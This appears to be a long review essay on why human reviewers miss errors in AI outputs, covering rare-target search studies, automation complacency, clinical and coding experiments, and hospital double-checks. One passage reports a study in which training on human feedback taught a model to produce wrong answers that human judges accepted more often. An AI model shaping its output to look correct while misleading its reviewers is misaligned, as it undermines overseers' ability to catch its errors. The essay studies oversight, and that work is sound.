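If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, this puts the criterion at c = ln β / d′. The last column below applies the formula to an imaginary observer who wants as many right answers as possible and so treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. With a sensitivity of 3, this observer matches the volunteers at 50% prevalence.

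| Prevalence | Targets the volunteers missed | Targets the imaginary observer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

On this assumption, the volunteers shifted their criterion in the right direction, but less far than the most accurate strategy required. But if a missed target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, an observer should keep a neutral criterion at 1% prevalence. Missing a bomb in a suitcase is surely more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and approving a dose ten times too high may be too.

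Later work suggests that rarity affects search at two points. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that the criterion and the time people spent before answering "no target" varied with prevalence, while sensitivity stayed the same. They concluded that people separately adjust how much evidence they want about each object and how soon they give up. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare. A clinic reviewer could glance at a wrong dose and let it pass, or approve the draft before reaching the dose. For displays that change as people watch, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rules out early quitting as the explanation.

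Some misses appear to be slips in responding. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes how Fleck and Mitroff reduced the effect by letting people correct their last response. Those people had apparently seen the target but had already given the habitual answer, much like a capture error in Norman's scheme. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in harder searches resembling baggage screening. An undo button would therefore help with only some errors.

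Higher stakes also reduce misses, within limits. *Graded prioritisation* found that rewarding people for finding a rare target weakened the tendency to miss rare targets, although prevalence outweighed reward when the two conflicted. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, people missed fewer of the hazards that looked more dangerous, but they still missed very dangerous ones more often when hazards were rare. The average harm of all errors therefore probably overstates the harm of the missed ones, at least when a reviewer can see the danger at a glance, which is not the case for a wrong digit in a dose.

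### Radiologists and players of a baggage game

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake and no professional training, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested 14 breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening work of an urban hospital. They added them slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

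The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, at least one of the six radiologists found each of the 15 cancers that they or their colleagues had missed in the clinic, and all six found the same seven. The signs of disease were therefore visible, and Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to rarity, which they expect to act mainly through the criterion.

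A stricter criterion may not be the only reason the radiologists missed more in the clinic. The false-positive rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using the pooled rates, sensitivity was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.8, a criterion strict enough to lower false positives from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, well below the 30% observed in the clinic. This calculation is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases, but it suggests that the radiologists may also have been worse at telling diseased from healthy cases in the clinic, perhaps because they had other work to do or stopped searching sooner.

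The laboratory session differed from the clinic in prevalence, but it was also a special exercise, so the results fit prediction 4 (that reviewers catch more in a special check) about as well as prediction 1. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. They also explain that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because clinicians would notice at once if half, or even a tenth, of their screening patients had cancer.

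A member of the team estimates in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. According to the article, people have little voluntary control over the effect and cannot overcome it by telling themselves that the target matters.

The cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic included difficult ones as well as easy ones. All six readers later found seven of these cancers, six of which had one of the top two difficulty ratings used. Only three of the eight that some readers missed again were rated that difficult. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that when faults are rare, reviewers can miss ones that take some effort to find as well as obvious ones. This complicates the distinction between inattention in routine work and difficulty in hard cases.

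#### Many kinds of error, each rarer than the total

Checkers usually look for more than one kind of fault. In a smartphone game that simulates airport screening, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 27% of the very rare items, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyses millions of trials from the game, describes the relationship between frequency and detection as logarithmic, so the detection rate falls by a similar number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency.

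If the clinic's errors came in ten equally common kinds, each would appear in only 0.05% of drafts. The overall error rate would overstate how often the reviewer meets any particular kind. A reviewer who had seen several wrong doses might catch most of them, yet miss the one reply written for a different patient. However, players of a phone game are not professional screeners, and some of the very rare items may have been hard to see for reasons other than their rarity.

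### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also make people broaden what they count as a target. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people judged the color of dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became scarcer, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Their judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way. If the same happened in the clinic, a reviewer would begin to object to harmless wording as drafts improved, and the criterion for objecting would fall instead of rising.

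Feedback is one explanation for the difference. People who learn about their mistakes tend to become more reluctant to report a rare target, while people who get no feedback may widen their idea of what counts as a target. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) addresses this question for visual search. A clinic reviewer seldom hears about a wrong draft that got through, so if feedback drives the low-prevalence effect, the effect could be weaker at the clinic than in Wolfe's laboratory.

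There are two reasons for doubt. First, radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare, even though they do not learn immediately that they have missed one. Second, Levari's participants had to judge a dot that was right in front of them, whereas a reviewer may never look at the dose, in which case a stricter standard for doubtful doses does not help.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

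In the experiments described so far, people did the searching themselves. When someone reviews AI outputs, a machine has already done most of the work, which is another reason not to look. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America built the best-known test of automation complacency.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment in which 24 adults used a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system watched four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to spot and correct each one that the system missed. For some participants, the system corrected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block. For others, it corrected 9 (56.25%) in every block. For the rest, it alternated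 between the two levels every ten minutes.

The researchers expected people to form a fixed opinion of a system that never changed and stop questioning it, and the results supported this. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven, people with the changing system caught significantly more of its failures. They were soon catching over 80%, while people with the constant system still caught few. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used the constant system improved but did not catch up with the other group.

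Whether the constant system caught 87.5% or 56.25% of faults made no significant difference. People became complacent even about a system that missed almost half the faults, as long as its reliability stayed constant. This counts against a simple version of prediction 1, because the rarer failures were not significantly harder to catch. However, the groups were small, and even the more reliable system left participants a fault to find every five minutes on average.

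Failures were much rarer in other experiments. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, found that people monitored worse as reliability rose. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, had the automation fail only once in a session, and people doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure when it came late than when it came early. Together with the 1992 results, these findings suggest that the rarity of failures affects monitoring most at the very low failure rates where a good AI system operates, and that steady reliability also affects it. Both conditions apply to an AI system that is right 99.5% of the time, week after week.

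#### The part played by other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the experiment with 40 people over four half-hour sessions and added a condition in which participants only watched the gauges. In that condition, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded more generally in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

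This limits what the experiments can explain. A doctor who clears AI drafts between patients has other work to do, as did the participants with a joystick. A clerk who only approves drafts all day is closer to the single-task condition, and complacency in Parasuraman's sense may not be the clerk's main problem. But the clerk still has to spot rare errors over long sessions, much like Mackworth's cadets, who also had only one task.

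#### Moray and Inagaki's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. People who monitor several things have to divide their attention among them, and they should check less often on whatever seldom goes wrong. Even someone who did this perfectly would miss a fault that came and went between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the person checked with how often they should have.

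In the flight simulator, an uncorrected fault lasted ten seconds, so only a participant who looked at the gauges at least every ten seconds could be sure to catch every fault. Someone who looked every 30 seconds would catch about a third. The researchers had also told participants that the gauges were automated and that they should concentrate on steering and fuel, so a participant who followed these instructions could score badly without having misjudged anything.

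Sensible sampling is a less convincing explanation of the difference between the groups. People whose system always caught 9 of the 16 faults had 7 left to find in each block, while those with the changing system had an average of 4.5. The first group therefore had more reason to look at the gauges, yet caught a smaller share. A changing system may also deserve more looks because its user cannot predict it, but that would not easily explain a gap this persistent.

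The objection remains strong for the most important comparison here, between reliable and unreliable AI. It applies the same reasoning to attention that Lijo's model applies to checking time. To address it, later studies, some of which Parasuraman and Manzey review, recorded which information people opened before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. An equivalent study of AI review would record whether the reviewer opened the patient's chart before approving a dose, and how much time and attention the check would have taken.

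#### Following wrong advice

Complacency involves failing to look, whereas automation bias is following a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Automation bias can cause an error even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students perform a simulated flight task with gauges they knew were accurate. Some students also had an automated aid that told them when to act. A few times, the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, and a few other times it recommended an action that the gauges contradicted.

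Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid failed to mention, while those with it responded correctly to only 59%. The unaided students' results show that these events were easy to notice. Students with the aid made omission errors, missing events because they expected the aid to point them out. They also made commission errors, following the aid's wrong advice about 65% of the time.

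Approving an AI draft that the record contradicts resembles a commission error, and failing to notice that a draft leaves out a drug interaction resembles an omission error. In their synthesis, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. They report both in experts and novices, and conclude that practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent bias. This is further reason not to expect much from reminders, although it does not show whether extra time would help.

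### From gauges and guns to documents

Observers in these experiments have learned to look for signals they can recognise at once, such as a pointer that jumps twice, a hammer in a picture or a needle away from its centre. Errors in a document or a computer program usually have no fixed appearance, and to find them a reviewer may have to compare two sources, know some medicine or notice that a sentence is missing.

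Comparison tasks, at least, seem open to the same effect. In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014), Papesh and Goldinger asked people to compare faces with photographs on identity cards, and they missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare. Comparing the dose in a draft with the dose in a record is a similar task, although two doses either match or don't, while two photographs of one person can look quite different.

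Experiments on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while looking for something else, are more relevant to unexpected errors. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a matchbox-sized image of a gorilla. Many had looked straight at it. In another study, eleven of twelve eye specialists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked whether a patient had melanoma.

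These results weaken prediction 3, that odd-looking errors will stand out more than errors that resemble correct output. People can miss something as odd as a gorilla in a lung scan. An odd error may stand out only when it is in something the reviewer is already checking. For example, a clinic reviewer who checks only the drug and dose could approve a reply with a bizarre final paragraph.

An AI system can have a similar blind spot. Shin gave language models written descriptions of scans that mentioned both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reported the life-threatening problem nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A doctor who asked about the nodule and then reviewed the answer with the nodule in mind could easily miss the same problem. The request would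 have narrowed both the AI's output and the doctor's check, so the two would not be independent.

We can learn much less from these experiments about the biologist's problem, because their targets are ones that people recognise readily once they notice them, or that other experts found in the same images. Prediction 7, that fully alert reviewers miss more in hard cases, therefore needs a different kind of test, in which people check complete AI outputs for errors that take varying amounts of reasoning to recognise.

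## Controlled experiments with people checking AI outputs

In recent years, researchers have asked doctors, programmers and others to judge AI outputs containing errors the researchers already knew about. In four of these experiments, reviewers accepted about 40% to 70% of the wrong outputs. By contrast, Wolfe's volunteers, who looked for tools in cluttered pictures, missed only 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one. Errors were common in the AI experiments too, so rarity cannot be the main reason reviewers missed so many.

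### Messages to patients

The experiment closest to the clinic reviewer's job is *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025). Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to common patient questions and could edit each reply before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four of the replies (22%) contained errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

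PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors and missed two-thirds of them on average. At least 13 doctors missed any given error, and only one caught all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so for every error, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

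The four errors take different amounts of thought to spot. A doctor can spot a misspelled drug name by reading carefully, but has to make a diagnosis to spot ketoacidosis. Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed the misspelling. One example of each kind is too few for a firm comparison, but the doctors clearly did not catch the easy error reliably. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that they also caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

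Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became complacent and less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That explanation seems incomplete. At 36 seconds a message, the doctors would have reviewed all 18 messages in about 11 minutes, whereas Mackworth's cadets got worse over half an hour or more. Errors were also not rare, since more than one draft in five was wrong. It is not obvious that the doctors were sensibly saving time, either. In Lijo's worked example, the best policy when a fifth of drafts are wrong is to miss about 4% of the errors, although the doctors didn't know the error rate and no real patient was at risk.

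Because all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, the experiment cannot show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies. It shows that doctors can review routine messages poorly, but without a harder task for comparison, it cannot show whether they review hard cases any better.

### Clinical notes

People seem to do much better at checking medical notes that doctors dictate to speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, reviewers corrected about seven in eight of the faulty notes.

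This is a before-and-after comparison, not a trial with planted errors, but it is the best result for human review among these studies. One possible reason is that most of the notes needed correcting, which gave reviewers reason to read closely. Another is that a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while an error in a fluent AI-written reply reads like the rest of the text. The second explanation would fit prediction 3, that reviewers miss more of the errors that resemble correct output.

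Time may also matter. *For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, more than seven times the 36 seconds that doctors spend on a message. They still missed clinically important errors, and omissions were particularly hard to spot.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An AI system's reliability can also change while people are using it. In Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers call the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students.

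The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then edited its advice so that it was wrong about one of the first ten recordings, four of the second ten, five of the third ten and all of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block of ten were abnormal, and the researchers had run a pilot to keep the blocks similar in difficulty.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so every wrong answer there was an AI error that the participant had accepted, a miss rate of 42%. The miss rate can't be calculated from the averages for the earlier blocks, because they combine missed errors with good advice that participants rejected. But participants were not simply approving everything in those blocks. In the first, the AI was right on about 90% of recordings, so participants must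 have overruled roughly 10% to 20% of its correct advice to score 81%.

#### Judging first did not help

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this "judge first" rule to help people override bad advice. But in the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice before answering. The judge-first group's initial accuracy had held steady throughout, so in the last block they often classified a sound correctly and then changed to the wrong answer after seeing the advice.

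That was reasonable for anyone who believed the 96% figure. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time (an invented number) and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. When the doctor and the AI disagree, one of them must be right, and the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement are

AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24

doctor right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03

The AI is then eight times as likely to be right, so the doctor should defer to it. Forming an independent opinion first is of little use to a reviewer who has good reason to think the AI's opinion is better.

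The rise in disagreements should have been a warning that the AI was becoming less reliable. The same doctor would disagree with it about three recordings in ten in the first block and seven or eight in the last. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 8 of the 24 people who judged first said they had noticed it becoming less reliable, compared with 10 of the other 24. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants came to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

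The trial is a poor test of whether common errors are easier to catch. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another as an extra clue that something was wrong. This may have confused people about the sound itself.

The experiment shows that review can fail for reasons that have little to do with routine. Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked, and half of them had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Those participants had paid attention and still deferred to the AI.

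### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an AI's output as well as read it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

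Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants left 43 in the code they handed in, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced what participants did before handing in the code, and their counts divide the failures as follows.

| What the participant did | Silent defects handed in |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
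| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six cases in the first row resemble Doctorow's green button. In one task, for example, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would necessarily expose this error. To find it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

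The 23 general checks are harder to interpret, because a practised reviewer might rerun the supplied example out of habit, while a beginner might do so because they can't think of a better test. More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

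People who fixed a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as people who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). This doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, because repairing the code takes time too. The successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that judges reviewers by how busy they look could give less effective reviewers higher ratings.

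#### Differences between tasks

The share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. The agent, the error rate and the working conditions were the same in both, so the difference probably came from how hard each defect was to find. Dissanayake and colleagues did not plan this variation, and with about 12 attempts at each task the percentages are rough. The difference is still much larger than in Wolfe's experiment, where participants missed 7% of common targets and 30% of rare ones. Dissanayake's result supports prediction 7, that attentive reviewers miss more when an error takes more reasoning to recognise.

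#### One good result and attention fades

The same experiment also provides some support for the claim about routine work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single good result is enough to undo the effect of a failure, then catching one error will do little to help a clinic reviewer catch the next one after approving 200 sound drafts.

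But the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of the silent defects, whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in that round.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users, and some described the same process. One checked the system's work at first and then stopped, explaining that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they chose to check less when little was at stake, which may be a reasonable way to save effort.

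Feedback seems to have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often as before but chose better tests. Practice may also have helped, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded from the results that there might be "a trap in the questions". A clinic reviewer who never learns which errors got through doesn't have results like these to prompt better checks.

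### Evidence that hard tasks are worse

The influential paper *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) supports the opposite of the routine-work claim. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They accepted its wrong answers more often when the maze was harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and so check less when checking is harder. In hard mazes, overreliance fell when an explanation made the answer easier to verify. A larger reward for accuracy also affected how much people relied on the AI.

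This reasoning resembles Lijo's model but has a different implication for hard cases. If effort discourages checking, the biologist with a complicated analysis has more reason to skip the check than the clinic reviewer, whose drafts take seconds to compare with the record. High volume could reverse this, because even a short check on one draft delays hundreds of others.

A second problem is that training can make a model's errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted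 rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems.

This experimental result supports the concern that training on human feedback favours work that merely looks correct. The short time limit also matters, because the reviewers had to do a difficult task quickly.

#### Later results

Experiments with a simulated maze guide and the language models of 2024 are weak evidence about the systems people use now. Later experiments have mostly had similar results on difficulty, but they do not repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison of a model before and after training.

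*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 test questions on which an AI model had low confidence, so a combined human-AI system would pass them to people. The model was wrong on 76 of them (62%). When people saw the model's wrong answers, they adopted them more than half the time. One form of assistance made people much more accurate than they were unaided on questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on questions it got wrong. Sending uncertain cases to a person therefore helps less than it seems to if the person sees the model's answer first.

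In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a task that looks easier. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. Some software researchers have proposed that people review these short statements instead of whole programs. Eighty-six Python programmers each judged ten assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Half of the assertions were wrong.

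One wrong assertion was for a function that returns the items two lists share, without repeats. The assertion did not remove repeats from its own list, so it would reject some of the function's correct results. It looks plausible until someone tries it on a list containing the same number twice.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both judgements. These rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3. The programmers were somewhat reluctant to object, but their main problem was that they could barely tell right from wrong. Wolfe's volunteers had a sensitivity of about 3 at the same 50% prevalence, so the rarity of errors cannot account for the difference.

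Comments explaining the assertions in plain English did not help overall. Poor comments made programmers less accurate than good comments did, and more confident than no comments did. This is a milder version of the problem Wen and colleagues found, since persuasive text raised confidence without improving judgement.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern over three rounds of evaluating answers from several language models. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and accepted wrong answers that were well written. But the researchers changed the scoring method along with the tasks, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

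These results cast doubt on the idea that reviewers catch errors in difficult work because it holds their attention. Reviewers can be attentive, active and confident while accepting most of the errors. Human review could still fail most in routine work, but only if the rarity of errors and the volume of work raise the miss rate there by more than difficulty raises it elsewhere.

### Errors are more common in experiments

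The experiments have tested rarity and volume much less thoroughly than difficulty.

| Experiment | Outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | 22% | 67% |
| Kaufman and colleagues, assertions | 50% | 51% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, code | 67%, half of them visibly | 61% of silent defects |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block of heart sounds | 100% | 42% |

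Even the lowest figure, 22%, is 44 times the invented clinic's 0.5% error rate. Researchers have a practical reason to use such high rates. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, which compares AI and human proofreaders, explains that a high density of errors makes it possible to compare them efficiently with a limited sample. Its test sets had a higher error rate than the 14.6% found in 800 consecutive real reports, and the researchers describe the results as a stress test of the ability to detect errors.

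The low-prevalence effect suggests that the same people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer, and signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much larger. Wolfe's volunteers missed more at 1% prevalence than at 50%, by an amount equivalent to raising their threshold for objecting by about 0.95 standard deviations. If the programmers who judged assertions raised their threshold by the same amount and their sensitivity stayed the same, their miss rate would rise from 51% to about 84%.

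A cautious estimate for Biro's doctors uses the smaller shift that Wolfe's volunteers made between 10% and 1%, which would take the doctors from 67% to about 82%. Both results are extrapolated from people looking for tools in pictures, so they are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

Experiments also tend to stop before the work becomes routine. Kaufman and colleagues gave each person ten assertions because pilot participants began to lose attention after ten. This limit suited a study of judgement, but it removed the effect that a study of high-volume review would need to measure. Participants may also suspect that the researchers have planted errors, as the programmer who expected a trap did.

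Other differences from real work could make experiments overstate how often reviewers miss errors. One participant in the coding study said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to deserve much effort, whereas a doctor answering a real patient may take more care. Reviewers at work also learn which errors their system tends to make, but only if they find out about them.

Errors are common in some routine work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a companion audit of three AI systems that write notes from recorded consultations. The audit found at least one failure in 31% of 565 notes, and two of the three products had recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The lead author works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI outputs and so has an interest in such findings. But if 31% is typical, the prevalence in Biro's experiment is realistic for clinical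 notes, and the extrapolation to 1% applies only to more reliable systems.

### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether routine or difficulty matters more, a researcher would have to vary difficulty, error prevalence and volume separately with the same reviewers. Short messages to patients would suit this well, because drafts of equal length can contain errors that take very different amounts of thought to catch. An easy error might be a dose that differs from the patient's record, while a hard one might be reassuring advice to a patient whose symptoms together suggest a blood clot.

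Suppose 50 doctors have 36 seconds for each draft. The design below uses error rates of 2% and 20%, and half of the errors in every condition are hard.

| Condition | Drafts per doctor | Errors per doctor | Time per doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare errors, high volume | One session of 200 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Rare errors, low volume | Ten sessions of 20 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Common errors, high volume | One session of 200 | 40 | 2 hours |
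| Common errors, low volume | One session of 20 | 4 | 12 minutes |

Each condition would then provide at least 100 easy and 100 hard errors across the group, enough to estimate each miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. The experiment would take each doctor a little over six hours. Lowering the rare error rate to the clinic's 0.5% would require four times as many drafts in the first two conditions and bring each doctor's total to about 18 hours.

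Several further measures would avoid the ambiguities of earlier experiments. Different doctors should meet the conditions in different orders, so that tiredness or practice does not favour one condition. The researchers should count how many sound drafts each doctor wrongly changes, to separate the ability to spot errors from a general readiness to make changes. They should also record whether the doctor opened the patient's record, to show whether a doctor who missed an error didn't look or looked but didn't understand.

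At the end of the experiment, each doctor should re-examine the drafts they misjudged, mixed with sound ones and without a time limit. Evans and colleagues did something similar with mammograms. If a doctor catches an error the second time, they were able to spot it, so attention, expectation or haste probably explains the original miss, whereas an error they miss again is more likely to be beyond their ability.

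If the claim about routine work is right, doctors will miss a larger share of easy errors when errors are rare and volume is high than of hard errors when errors are common and volume is low. If they miss a larger share of the hard errors instead, difficulty matters more than routine, at least over the ranges tested. On the evidence so far, it also seems quite likely that doctors may do worst on hard errors in the rare, high-volume condition, where nothing distinguishes the two drafts with hard errors from the other 198. Both sides of the argument would then be partly right, and hard cases in routine work would be the most dangerous.

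Six hours, or even 18, would not reproduce months of habit. To study the effect of that habit, researchers would have to add faulty drafts to a working clinic's ordinary queue and stop any that a doctor approved from reaching a patient.

None of the experiments above crosses the three factors, and it is unclear whether any other experiment does. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied difficulty. Schlicker and colleagues varied the error rate, but in a fixed order and never below 10%. In the coding study, difficulty varied by accident while the error rate stayed the same.

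Lijo ran a controlled experiment on how the error rate affects checking, but the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked AI-drafted briefs on company finances and could look up one line of a financial statement at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each look-up as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When Lijo told it the true error rate, the model checked more as errors became more common, but not in the pattern Lijo's theory predicted. Lijo notes that the test provides no direct evidence about people.

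## Observation of people checking at work

Researchers can study long-standing checking habits by watching people who already check work as part of their jobs. Much of this evidence comes from hospitals and aircraft, where colleagues have checked one another's work for decades. Studies of people who oversee AI systems are newer and smaller.

### Second checks on a children's ward

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied this practice at a children's hospital in Sydney. Human Reliability, a safety consultancy, summarizes the study in its article *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

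For most drugs, hospital policy required an independent check, in which the second nurse worked through the order, the calculation and the prepared dose without the first nurse saying what to expect. But the first nurse nearly always gave some of this information ("can you check this is 5 milligrams of morphine?"). Researchers call this a primed check, and it makes the second nurse likely to repeat any error the first nurse made.

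| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed second check | 3,332 (94%) | 416 (26%) |
| Fully independent checks | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

Nurses almost always made the required checks, but only 1% of the doses that needed an independent check received one. If the required checks had caught half of the errors, and the checked and unchecked doses were otherwise alike, the checked doses would have had about 36 errors per 100 instead of 72.

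The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses in the required group went without a full check. It may also understate the benefit of checking if nurses skipped it mainly for doses that seemed safe. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that a required check lowered the odds of an error by 11%. The plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so a modest benefit remains possible.

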